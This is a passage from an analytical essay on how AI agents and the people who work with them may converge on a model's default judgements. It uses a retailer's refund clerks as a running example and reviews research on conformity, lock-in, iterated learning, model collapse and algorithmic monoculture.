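Their main result concerns two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members talk mostly among themselves. If the AI updates too quickly, practically no single weighting of its training data would improve on having no AI across a range of plausible networks and levels of use. If it updates slowly enough, such weightings exist. A fast-updating AI trains on beliefs that the majority has reinforced and the AI itself has shaped, then feeds them back to everyone. Slower retraining only delays the outcome in the refund model, but it can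 change the outcome in theirs because their model has no permanent anchors to correct the early rounds.

### A separate model for each office

The retailer could also give each office its own agent. In the version by Thejaswi and colleagues with personalised models, a share *ρ* of the new data for an office's agent comes from that office, and the rest comes from all the offices together. With equal conformity weights and fixed anchors, the difference between any two offices is then the difference between their anchors multiplied by

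(1 − *λ*) / (1 − *ρλ*).

This is 0.4 when *ρ* is 0, as before, and 1 when *ρ* is 1, in which case each office returns to its own anchor and has an agent that matches it. Most of the benefit comes at high values of *ρ*. If half of the data is local, the offices settle at about 0.67, 0.44 and 0.39, and the gap is 0.29. Keeping a gap of 0.40, compared with the original 0.50, would require about 83 per cent of the data to be local.

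Local data would not keep the offices from converging to a pinned default if their anchors moved. The agents' rates would differ for a while, but each office would eventually match its own agent's rate, which would still include the pinned 0.9. Even with *ρ* at 1, the only equilibrium is 0.9 everywhere.

Acemoglu and colleagues make different assumptions and find that local systems help. When each group has first-hand information about its own topic and relies most on an AI system trained on that topic, learning improves on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing the local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. These assumptions fit a clerk's knowledge of local couriers and customers fairly well, but not her view of how forgiving a shop should be.

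Personalisation can also tie people to their own past. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people with personal assistants that learn their values and then pull them towards what the assistant has learned. Meanwhile, the values that would suit people's circumstances keep changing, and people adjust to them by experience. If circumstances change at a steady speed, people stay behind by

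speed × (*a* + *l*) / (*l* × *e*),

where *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *l* how fast the assistant learns and *e* how fast people learn from experience. With the values that Tomašev and colleagues use by default (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), people are 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, they would be 20 steps behind.

They compare the assistant to a stubborn member of the group, though its position slowly follows the user's. Similarly, an office with a fully local agent might keep refusing claims at its old rate after its couriers become less reliable. The formula has *e* in the denominator, so the lag grows as people get less feedback, and clerks get very little feedback on ambiguous claims.

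### When confidence feeds on itself

In all these models, influence is a share of a fixed total, so a clerk who gives the agent more weight gives her own view less. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead studies what happens when people add the AI model's confidence to their own.

One AI model and a group of users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user takes a new, imprecise measurement. Each also hears the model's current estimate and adds it to her own evidence, counting it according to how confident the model is and how far she trusts it. The model does the same with each user's estimate. Let *s* be the model's trust in each user and *t* each user's trust in the model, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value and 0 means ignoring it. The theorem is that the group locks in to a false belief if

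(number of users) × *s* × *t* > 1.

Below that threshold, the group's belief converges on the truth.

The reason is double counting. Suppose the model gains one unit of confidence. Each user adds *t* units to her own, and the model then adds *s* × *t* units back from each user. After one round trip, the original unit has returned as the product on the left of the inequality. If the product is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each round trip and new measurements dominate. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time. Errors in the early measurements then determine the answer, because later evidence arrives too slowly to change it.

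With many users, even small trust weights can exceed the threshold. If the retailer's three offices have a dozen clerks each, trust weights of 0.15 give 36 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.81, and after ten round trips an echo shrinks to about an eighth of its original size. Weights of 0.2 give 1.44, and the echo grows to about 38 times its original size over the same number of trips. With 100 users, any weights above 0.1 exceed the threshold.

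The threshold is even easier to cross if the clerks also listen to each other. The general theorem covers any pattern of trust, and its result depends on whether repeated rounds of exchange amplify or weaken confidence. In the example with weights of 0.15, the group would cross the threshold if each clerk also gave each of the other 35 a trust weight of just over 0.005.

The theorem assumes that a true value exists and that everyone keeps measuring it. No measurement could show clerks the true share of late claims to approve, so as a group they cannot lock in to a false one. But clerks also form beliefs about facts, such as how lenient head office wants them to be. Suppose head office would prefer them to approve 50 per cent of late claims, but the agent reports that the company's practice is to approve 90 per cent. Clerks take this as a sign of what head office wants, and the agent then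 treats their rulings as confirmation. The theorem describes this mistake quite well. It would fit beliefs about what colleagues expect less well, because those expectations change as the beliefs spread.

It also assumes that users treat the model as an independent source. A clerk who knew that the agent's estimate already contained her own could subtract it, and the echo would stop. She can't easily know this when an approved claim carries only a colleague's name, and Yousif, Aboody and Keil's experiments suggest that people don't make the correction even when they can see that several reports share a source. Training may help AI systems correct for shared sources. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give less weight to reports that only pass on earlier ones. In a simulated loop where an AI's report returned through one to three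 people who added no new evidence, this training reduced three measures of error by averages of 65 to 77 per cent for one family of models and 79 to 91 per cent for another.

The number of users matters only because the model adds up their reports. If it averaged them, *s* would be 1 divided by the number of users, and the condition would reduce to *t* > 1. Each clerk would then have to trust the agent's stated confidence more than her own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so a very large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. They also extend the theorem to trust that changes over time. Under some technical conditions, lock-in still follows if trust changes slowly enough and always stays clearly above the threshold. Fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people work against lock-in. Qiu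 and colleagues don't determine how strong these effects are, but they look for signs of the loop in simulations and chat records.

### Chains of learners

People also leave offices, and developers retire models. Research on *iterated learning* covers this kind of succession. Each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, used this idea to explain how languages change. Their learners start with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible rule before they see any examples, and update it with Bayes' rule. If each learner then picks a rule at random in proportion to the updated probabilities, the probability that a learner follows a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability over many generations, whatever the first learner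 saw.

A small example shows how. Suppose that an office can be lenient and approve 90 per cent of late claims, or strict and approve 40 per cent. Every new clerk begins by thinking there is a 70 per cent chance that it is lenient, and sees just one ruling by her predecessor. If it is an approval, Bayes' rule raises the chance to

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.84.

If the decision a clerk sees is a refusal, the chance that she becomes lenient falls to 0.28. A strict predecessor approves four claims in ten, so the next clerk becomes lenient with probability 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.50. After a lenient predecessor, the probability is about 0.78. In a chain that begins with a strict clerk, the chance that each successor is lenient is therefore 50 per cent, then 65, then 68, then 70, which is the prior, and it stays there. Each clerk used the evidence she had, but she had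 only a little and relied on the same prior as every other clerk for the rest.

More evidence slows convergence but doesn't change where it ends. If each clerk saw ten rulings instead of one, each new clerk would move the chain only about a tenth of the remaining distance to 70 per cent. Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate. It includes everything that makes one rule easier to adopt than another, such as earlier experience or limited memory. The newcomers' own view of the wandering light in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment therefore worked much like a prior.

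The result also seems to hold for learners less idealized than those in the proof. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Michael Kalish and colleagues found in 2007 that people learning how two quantities were related drifted within four generations to the simple rule that more of one means more of the other, regardless of what the first person saw. Vanessa Ferdinand and colleagues showed in 2019 that learners that use trial and error instead of Bayes' rule drift similarly.

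The result depends on several conditions that an office may not meet.

- *The learners share a prior.* Copies of one model largely do, so the theorem suits agents that read each other's old files better than it suits clerks. Suppose that clerks with a 30 per cent prior for leniency alternate with models that have a 70 per cent prior, and each sees one ruling by the other. About 36 per cent of the clerks and 61 per cent of the models then end up lenient.
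- *They choose in proportion to the probabilities.* Learners who always pick the likeliest rule can exaggerate the prior. In the example with one ruling, the share of lenient clerks would settle at 80 per cent instead of 70. With a 90 per cent prior, they would all be lenient, because a single refusal could not change anyone's mind.
- *They can always change.* If an office could never leave either practice once it had adopted it, the first clerk's choice would decide everything.
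- *They learn only from the previous learner.* A clerk who studies several colleagues, or who can see that most late claims really do follow late deliveries, brings in information that can keep the chain away from the prior.

The amount of training also matters. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that a suitable training schedule can stop the prior from taking over, whereas fixed-length sessions soon lose what the first learner knew. The method keeps the original set of rules dominant but doesn't preserve their exact proportions. A retailer that used it might keep both strict and lenient practices, but not the original ratio of one lenient office in three.

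A chain of learners can also reveal a model's prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does this by repeatedly putting a model's answers into its next prompt as examples. It cautions that neural networks are still far from the ideal learners in the theorem. The retailer could run a similar test with a few dozen late claims, starting one chain from the strictest office's files and another from the most lenient office's. If both chains drifted to about 90 per cent approval, the agent would probably be lenient in any office where it learned from its own past rulings. If they stayed far apart, the starting files would matter more than the agent's prior, at least for as long as the test ran.

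## Evidence that a loop between people and models has run

Equations can show that people and models would settle on one practice under certain assumptions. We need data to tell whether this has begun to happen anywhere, and a full demonstration would have three steps.

1. People who work with a model change their own judgement, compared with similar people who work without it.
2. A later model that learns from their decisions differs from one that learns from the comparison group.
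3. People who then work with the later model change further than people who work with its counterpart.

In an earlier example, clerks who worked with the agent increased their approval rate for late claims from 40 to 70 per cent, while a comparison group went from 40 to 45 per cent. A developer could train a new agent on the decisions each group made without help, then give each new agent to a separate group of new clerks. If the agent trained on the 70 per cent group made its clerks more lenient than the other agent did, the original default would have passed through people into a new model and back to people.

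Even that would show only that a loop can run. The sixth premise also requires the offices to become alike and end up near the agent's original 90 per cent, and establishing this would take several rounds.

### Sad faces and happy faces

The closest experiment is in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which had 1,401 participants across all its studies. In the main task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so every set had a correct answer, and exactly half of the sets were more sad.

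Fifty people judged 100 sets each and answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the task, when the figure was 56.7 per cent. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, and it classified 65.3 per cent of them as "more sad".

To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the same kind of network on other sets of answers.

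| Answers used for training | "More sad" in those answers | "More sad" from the network |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50% | 51% |
| Correct, apart from a 3-point tilt | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' own | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with a 3-point tilt | 53% | 100% |

When the answers are unrelated to the faces, a network will be right most often if it always guesses the more common answer. The participants' answers were correct only 63 per cent of the time, so the network had a lot of noise to handle by guessing this way.

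Rulings on ambiguous cases are probably noisy too, so a model trained on them could also turn clerks' slight preference for approval into a much stronger one.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias (49.9 per cent of their answers were "more sad"). They then judged 300 more sets. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds, and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in people's initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set. Over the 300 sets, 56.3 per cent of these initial answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7 per cent in the first 50 sets to 61.4 per cent in the last 50.

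The researchers also ran the chain with people in the network's place. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets, answering "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time. Another group then saw their answers and did not become more biased. The researchers misled two further groups about whose answers they were seeing.

| Real source | What participants were told | "More sad", first 50 and last 50 trials | Answers changed after disagreement |
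|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 50.7% → 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% → 55.3% | 17% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% → 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No significant trend | 11% |

Both the source and the label mattered, because the network was more biased than the people it replaced and participants learned more from answers they believed came from an AI. An agent's approval filed under a clerk's name resembles the case in the second row, where the bias grew less than half as much as in the first. Hiding the agent's part might weaken its influence on someone reading the files. But a clerk who sees a colleague's name on an approval learns something about how her office works, and the participants had no such reason to care what a stranger thought about faces.

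Learning from a machine also improved people's judgement when the machine was accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their own overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were about the same size. In the late-refund example, nobody could tell whether the agent was more like the accurate algorithm or the biased one.

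A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, and a question closer to social expectations. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4 per cent of the time. After they looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, which it had drawn as white men in 85 per cent of cases, they picked the white man 38.2 per cent of the time. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

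These experiments go from people to a model and back to people, which is more than any other study here does with real participants. But nobody trained a second network on the answers of people biased by the first. The answers used to train the first network had a bias of 3.1 points, and its new users had a bias of 11.4 points by the last block, so another round might well have increased the bias further. The bias might also have shrunk, because people working alone tended to lose theirs with practice. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

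### A hundred simulated opinions

Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem gives a threshold for lock-in, also simulated the process with language models. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations. Another copy played an expert. In each round, the expert read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the expert. A larger model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 at one extreme to 1 at the other.

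On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. For example, opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had gathered around 0.9.

Plain averaging would have brought the two camps together near 0.5, so something else must have pushed them outwards. The model may have favoured one side of the topic, or it may have restated the more popular view a little more firmly each time. Rerunning one topic many times from a balanced start would help separate these explanations, since the same side should keep winning if the model favours it.

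The expert in the simulation was never retrained. It read the current opinions in each round, much as an agent might search a claims database, so the simulation fits the fast route better than the slow one. The simulated people were also copies of one model and received no new evidence from outside. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement among language models, but clerks in three offices have much less in common than copies of one model do.

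### Traces in real use

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a separate website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and focused on the 2.5 per cent of ideas most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

To measure diversity, they arranged about 5.4 million ideas in a tree, with small clusters of related ideas inside larger ones. For two ideas picked at random from users' messages, let *t* be the number of ideas in the smallest cluster that contains both, and *T* the number in the whole tree. The diversity score is

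1 − log(average of *T*/*t*) / log *T*.

It is 1 if the ideas are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. The logarithms compress the scale, so halving every *t* would lower the score by only about 0.045.

If the loop existed, diversity should fall over time and start falling faster whenever a new model version replaced an old one. The first prediction had weak support, because diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The second had stronger support, because the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with data. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo version, however, only two of six diversity measures showed a significant fall, and one showed a rise.

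Qiu and colleagues show the size of these site-wide changes only in graphs, but their separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users allows a rough estimate. That analysis controls for the user, the date, the language and several other factors. Each version update was associated with a fall in the main measure of about 0.11 standard deviations of the variation those factors left unexplained, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The falls in two other measures were the same size and significant, and those in the remaining three were close to zero.

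A changing mix of users and tasks could explain some of this. People may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, and those who found the answers dull may have left. Diversity fell with use among heavy users but rose among light ones, who were perhaps still discovering what a chatbot could do. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. The researchers looked for sudden bends in the trend because most outside influences change gradually. They accept that other events at about the same time can distort the results, and they call their evidence early-stage.

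Two other problems seem more serious here. Much of what people type to a chatbot responds to what it has just written, so a new version with narrower answers could narrow users' messages without changing anyone's mind. The study also doesn't show that the new versions had learned from people influenced by the old ones. OpenAI's documentation listed a training data cutoff of September 2021 for all the GPT-3.5 Turbo versions involved, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Those versions could have absorbed users' influence only in post-training, and outsiders can't see what went into that.

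Similar biases in people and models can easily be mistaken for evidence of a loop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that human forecasters and language models tend to make on different categories of question. If people had been picking up the models' biases, the two patterns should have become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Instead, the correlation fell from 0.87 before the release to −0.28 after it. The models had apparently inherited human biases from their training data, and so resembled people who had never used them. The fall doesn't prove that forecasters escaped the models' influence, because it may only reflect a different mix of questions.

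The spread of AI-associated words in speech raises the same difficulty. According to *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), some of those words may already have been spreading, and models may only have sped them up. The paper argues that researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record how much AI-generated language each one encountered to establish the cause.

### Why model collapse is a different matter

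The best-known research on models that learn from models concerns a loss of quality. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) popularized the term "model collapse" for this loss. When each model trains on its predecessor's output, rare cases disappear first. Later models produce a narrow range of output that no longer looks much like the original data.

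That result depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared two approaches, replacing human data with synthetic data in each round and adding the synthetic data to the existing data. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while adding to it keeps the error below about 1.65 times its initial value for any number of rounds.

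Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position* (2025) replies to such results that a fixed share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary, since models trained on accumulating data avoid it even as the real share shrinks towards zero. Much of the dispute is over whether a model has collapsed if its error stays bounded but more data no longer improves it.

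Neither sense covers what might happen to refunds. An agent and its successors can all approve 90 per cent of late claims in faultless prose, with every order number correct. Three offices could converge on the agent's default without any loss of quality. This could happen even without synthetic data, if clerks who had internalised the default wrote every ruling in the training set.

For the same reason, the usual remedy of adding real data may not work. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a fairly small amount of real data can stabilise a model that otherwise trains on its own output. If a tenth of each new training set comes from a fixed human source and the rest from the previous model, the distance between model and source shrinks by a tenth each round, leaving about a third after ten rounds. But this requires the human source to stay the same, and clerks who had internalised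 the agent's default would pull the next model towards that default.

Filtering for quality has a similar weakness. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* trained two language models on their own text for ten generations. The link between sentence structure and meaning first became more systematic, then decayed. Keeping only the 70 per cent of passages that did best on tests such as answering questions from the text preserved the link, but keeping a random 70 per cent did not. Ambiguous claims can't be filtered this way because they offer no such test.

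A default can also survive many generations without getting stronger. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or flattery, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When every generation started from the same original model, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. With enough examples, one trait persisted for at least 20 generations. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed a clear increase. Increases usually came with a loss of coherence, as in one increasingly optimistic model that ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

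The exception was a method that trains a model to prefer some answers over others. When each new model started from the previous one and learned to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's, traits reliably grew, often with little loss of coherence. Roe and colleagues meant this setup to represent users who always like the newest model best. They suggest that users' preferences may drift towards what models already do, but they assumed this drift, since the experiment had no users.

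### The nearest attempts to close the loop

As of late 2026, no known study has retrained a model on data from people influenced by an earlier model and then measured a further change in people. The closest studies either simulate the people or start with data from people whose exposure to AI is unknown.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026) studies models whose output affects the data they learn from next. The researchers simulated this loop under controlled conditions because they couldn't get preference data from real products. Across three tasks, the loop increased one of the two kinds of bias they measured and reduced the other.

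*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) is closer to a workplace, since reviewing scientific papers is skilled work that requires a lot of judgement. The researchers trained a model on a machine-learning conference's official reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it write new reviews. They mixed these with official reviews from 2024, with synthetic shares of 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent, and trained the next model on each mixture. The researchers call the conference's reviews "official" rather than "human" because some reviewers may have used AI. The 0 per cent mixture could therefore already contain part of a real loop, but the study could not detect it and did not measure whether any reviewer's judgement had changed.

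The missing steps would take little work to add in a laboratory. Glickman and Sharot already have answers from the same 50 people before and after they met the biased network. A researcher could train one new network on the earlier answers and another on an equal number of later ones, then let new participants work with one or the other. Refund clerks could do the same with a few hundred late claims, but they would have to rule on some of them before the agent arrived. An office that has already used an agent for two years could get those rulings only from its old files.

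## When convergence does harm, and how it could be interrupted

The seventh premise is that it would be bad for people and models to converge on the agents' defaults. This is a value judgement, so no experiment can settle it, but it depends on facts such as what customers gain when three offices become alike and what the clerks in each office stop noticing.

### The case for convergence

Before the agent arrived, a customer who returned a coat on day 41 had an 80 per cent chance of a refund at one office and a 30 per cent chance at another, and she could not choose which office handled her claim. Suppose two customers send identical claims to offices picked at random, and the outcome within an office depends on which clerk takes the claim. Under the old rates, they would get different answers about half the time. If every office approves 90 per cent of these claims, they would get different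 answers only 18 per cent of the time. Customers then know roughly what to expect, and clerks have less room to favour people they like.

An agent that refused 90 per cent of claims would also bring the figure down to 18 per cent. So consistency is a reason for the offices to converge, but not a reason to choose this agent's default over any other. The default may still be better than what it replaces. The strictest office's 30 per cent may come from a manager who disliked paying out, and the agent may be right that refusing a customer usually costs more than the refund. The retailer could check by approving or refusing a few hundred borderline claims at random and comparing what the two groups of customers spent over the next year.

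*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the fullest defence of convergence. Algorithmic monoculture is when everyone who makes a certain type of decision uses the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan point out that, besides being consistent, a single system may make bias easier to find and correct. Their argument is mostly about hiring, where critics fear that one algorithm would shut the same people out of every firm. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than a variety of algorithms would.

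That reply doesn't work for refunds, because the number of refunds isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it also fails in similar cases, such as film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. How much this matters depends on the shared agent's default. If the old offices ruled independently, a customer who tried all three would have been refused by all of them about 8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7). If a shared agent never changes its answer, 10 per cent of customers can't get a refund when it approves 90 per cent of requests, and 80 per cent can't when it approves 20 per cent.

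### Errors that no longer cancel out

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. An ambiguous claim has no correct ruling, but any ruling on it still depends on facts, such as whether the parcel was late. Suppose a courier's tracking system starts marking every parcel as delayed and the agent relies on it. All three offices then pay out on the same false excuse. Under the old arrangement, payouts would probably have risen more in some offices than in others, and the difference would have given head office a reason to investigate.

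*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each uses either its own manager's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both.

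A small example shows how convergence can do harm. Two firms hire in turn from three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each manager ranks the candidates correctly half the time, the algorithm does so 53 per cent of the time, and otherwise the rankings are random. The two hires are worth an average total of 12.71 if both firms use their managers, and 12.65 if both use the algorithm. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. When the algorithm puts the wrong person first, the second firm has to choose from the rest of the same faulty list. A separate ranking would give it another chance to spot the best candidate.

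The loss here is only about half a per cent. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extend the model to any number of firms and sources of advice, and prove that the best possible total is never more than twice what firms achieve when each chooses in its own interest. Their proof requires, roughly, that every source be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the sources share a strong enough bias, the loss has no limit.

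Both papers assume that candidates have a true value and that once one firm chooses a candidate, the other can't. A refund in one office doesn't limit the next office's choices, so the paradox doesn't apply to refunds. A fresh look is still valuable, for example when a customer appeals.

Hedden and Raghavan add that human managers make correlated mistakes too, and that a shared system can pool many opinions. In their simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate estimates chose the best candidates. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate did worst. The retailer could build an agent that averaged the judgements of all three offices, but it would have to keep asking the clerks what they thought, and it bought the agent to avoid doing that.

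### What the offices know

The strictest office may have a good reason for refusing so many claims. Perhaps its clerks know that a local courier records a parcel as late whenever a neighbour takes it in. If the clerks start approving 90 per cent of claims like everyone else, nothing will prompt recruits to learn this.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gives the classic model of how an organisation can lose such knowledge. It has 50 people, 30 facts that are each either true or false, and an organisational "code", meaning the beliefs built into the organisation's rules and procedures. People start with random beliefs or none, and the code starts with none. In each round, a person who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts its view with probability *p*₁. The code learns only from people who are right about more facts than it is. If those who disagree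 with it about a fact outnumber those who agree by *k*, it changes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*.

Here *p*₂ measures how readily the code learns. Nobody observes the facts directly, and people influence each other only through the code. Eventually, everyone agrees with the code on everything, including its remaining mistakes, and learning stops.

March found that organisations ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly and the people learned slowly. Suppose ten clerks are right about a courier, the code is wrong, and the code hasn't changed after three rounds. If *p*₁, each clerk's chance of adopting the code's view in a round, is 0.9, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them is still right. If *p*₁ is 0.1, about seven still are, and the code can learn from them.

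A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the useful variety, but the fast learners knew more until the organisation settled, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly. A clerk who keeps checking couriers for herself closes fewer files than one who accepts the agent's rulings, and much of the benefit of her checking goes to her colleagues.

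The danger was greatest when the facts changed. In one simulation, each fact had a 2 per cent chance of reversing in every round. With a fixed staff, the code's beliefs became more accurate at first, then less accurate until they were no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of the staff each round prevented the decline, because recruits knew less on average but disagreed with the code in useful ways. March warned that choosing recruits who already share the code's beliefs would weaken the effect. A clerk who has worked with the same agent for two years at another retailer would be such a recruit.

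An agent that every office shares works much like March's code, with two differences. The agent starts with its own default, and if the developer fixes that default, *p*₂ is effectively zero and the agent never learns what the clerks know. March's model also assumes that the organisation can tell who is right more often, which is possible for facts about couriers but not for views on leniency. March's result therefore supports keeping differences that reflect local facts, but has little bearing on differences of taste.

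*Knowledge Activation* (2026) follows March in warning that organisations that write down their procedures for AI agents may become very efficient at an inferior practice. It says that cases no procedure covers should give some protection, because the agent then falls back on general reasoning and so explores alternatives. This is doubtful for ambiguous claims, because every copy of the agent may fall back on the same default, and then all the offices would try the same practice.

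Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In their basic model, people choose in turn between two options, and each takes the option with the better record so far. A run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option. If each of three offices had a 20 per cent chance of abandoning it, all three would do so less than 1 per cent of the time if they kept separate records, but 20 per cent of the time if they shared one record, because they would all make the same mistake. They prove that, over a long enough period, people who share a record are more likely to misjudge which option is better. They also note that a few people who don't follow the recommendation can provide enough exploration for everyone.

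### Reviewers who already agree

Many employers rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes. A reviewer who has absorbed the agent's way of judging may read every file carefully and still miss the same mistakes the agent missed. If 100 claims rested on the false tracking records, a reviewer who distrusts couriers might catch 60, while one who has learned from the agent that late parcels justify refunds might catch 10. The second reviewer would agree with the agent more often, so a manager who looked only at the agreement rate would think the agent had improved.

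High agreement occurs in real systems. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2 per cent of the time. Of the prisoners it rated high-risk, 18 per cent reoffended. The officials may have been right to agree, since a warning can be useful even if it usually proves unnecessary. They may also have been relying on the program without coming to believe its ratings.

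This harm depends on internalisation more than the others do. An employer can deal with mere reliance by giving reviewers more time or fewer files, but more time won't help a reviewer whose own standard has changed.

### Rules that nobody chose

If the retailer handles 10,000 late claims a year at an average of £50, a rise in approvals from 50 to 90 per cent costs an extra £200,000. No manager approved that spending. The developer probably didn't choose it either, since it trained the model to be generally helpful and may never have considered late coats. Yet the developer has set a rule for how the retailer and other businesses that rent the same model spend their money, even though developers such as Anthropic acknowledge how far a model's choices can spread.

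The objection holds even if 90 per cent is the best possible rate, because it concerns who has the right to decide. It is more serious in a welfare office, where the law may give officials discretion so that an identifiable person answers for each decision. If the officials' sense of a fair ruling comes from a model's post-training, an applicant who appeals can question the official but not the source of the standard.

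Head office can remove this harm more easily than the other three. It can look at the approval rate, decide what rate it wants and put that in the agent's instructions. If it chooses 90 per cent, the rate stays the same but now has the company's authority. Head office has to look early, because new instructions won't undo a norm clerks have already formed.

### Why people may conform too much

Managers and clerks might be expected to stop copying an agent once the harm outweighed the benefit. They may not, because some of the harm falls on other people. Thejaswi and colleagues extend their model of AI-assisted writing to let writers choose how much to conform. Each writer weighs the benefit *b* of being close to the AI model's familiar style, the cost *c* of leaving her own preferred style, and the value *θ* of differing from other writers. If all writers are alike, each chooses a conformity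 weight of

(*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*),

while the best weight for the group as a whole is

(*b* − 2*θ*) / (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*).

Either weight is zero if its numerator would be negative. *θ* counts twice in the second formula because a writer's distinctive style also makes everyone else's more distinctive, a benefit she ignores when she chooses for herself. If *b* is 3 and *c* and *θ* are both 1, writers choose a weight of 0.67, but 0.50 would be best for the group. Their styles would be 2.25 times as diverse at 0.50, and Thejaswi and colleagues call this ratio the *price of monoculture*. If nobody values difference, *θ* is 0 and the two weights are equal, so conformity does no harm.

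The result assumes a model that never changes, payoffs that depend on squared distances, and writers who each depart from the model's style in an unrelated direction. Offices can't meet the last condition, because an approval rate can only be higher or lower than the agent's. The formulas therefore can't give a figure for refunds, but they are a reason to ask who benefits when one office differs. Customers mostly don't, but head office does if it compares the offices' results, and other offices do if they learn from the comparison. An office manager who thinks only of her own monthly figures will ignore both benefits, so she may well follow the agent too closely.

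Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, study a similar conflict between individuals and groups. In their model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find. They usually fall short by an amount *α*, but their results vary by an amount *β*, so a few surpass the teacher. On average, a learner ends up *α* − 0.577*β* below the teacher. In a group of *N* learners, the best skill rises in each generation by about

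*β*(log *N* + 0.577) − *α*.

AI reduces both *α* and *β*. In Zhong and colleagues' main comparison, *α* falls by 20 per cent and *β* by 5 per cent for light users, who do most of the work themselves. Both fall by half for heavy users, who let AI do most of it. The table shows the effect for 1,000 learners if *α* is 4 and *β* is 1 without AI.

| Use of AI | Average learner's distance below the teacher | Rise in the best skill per generation |
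|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3.5 |
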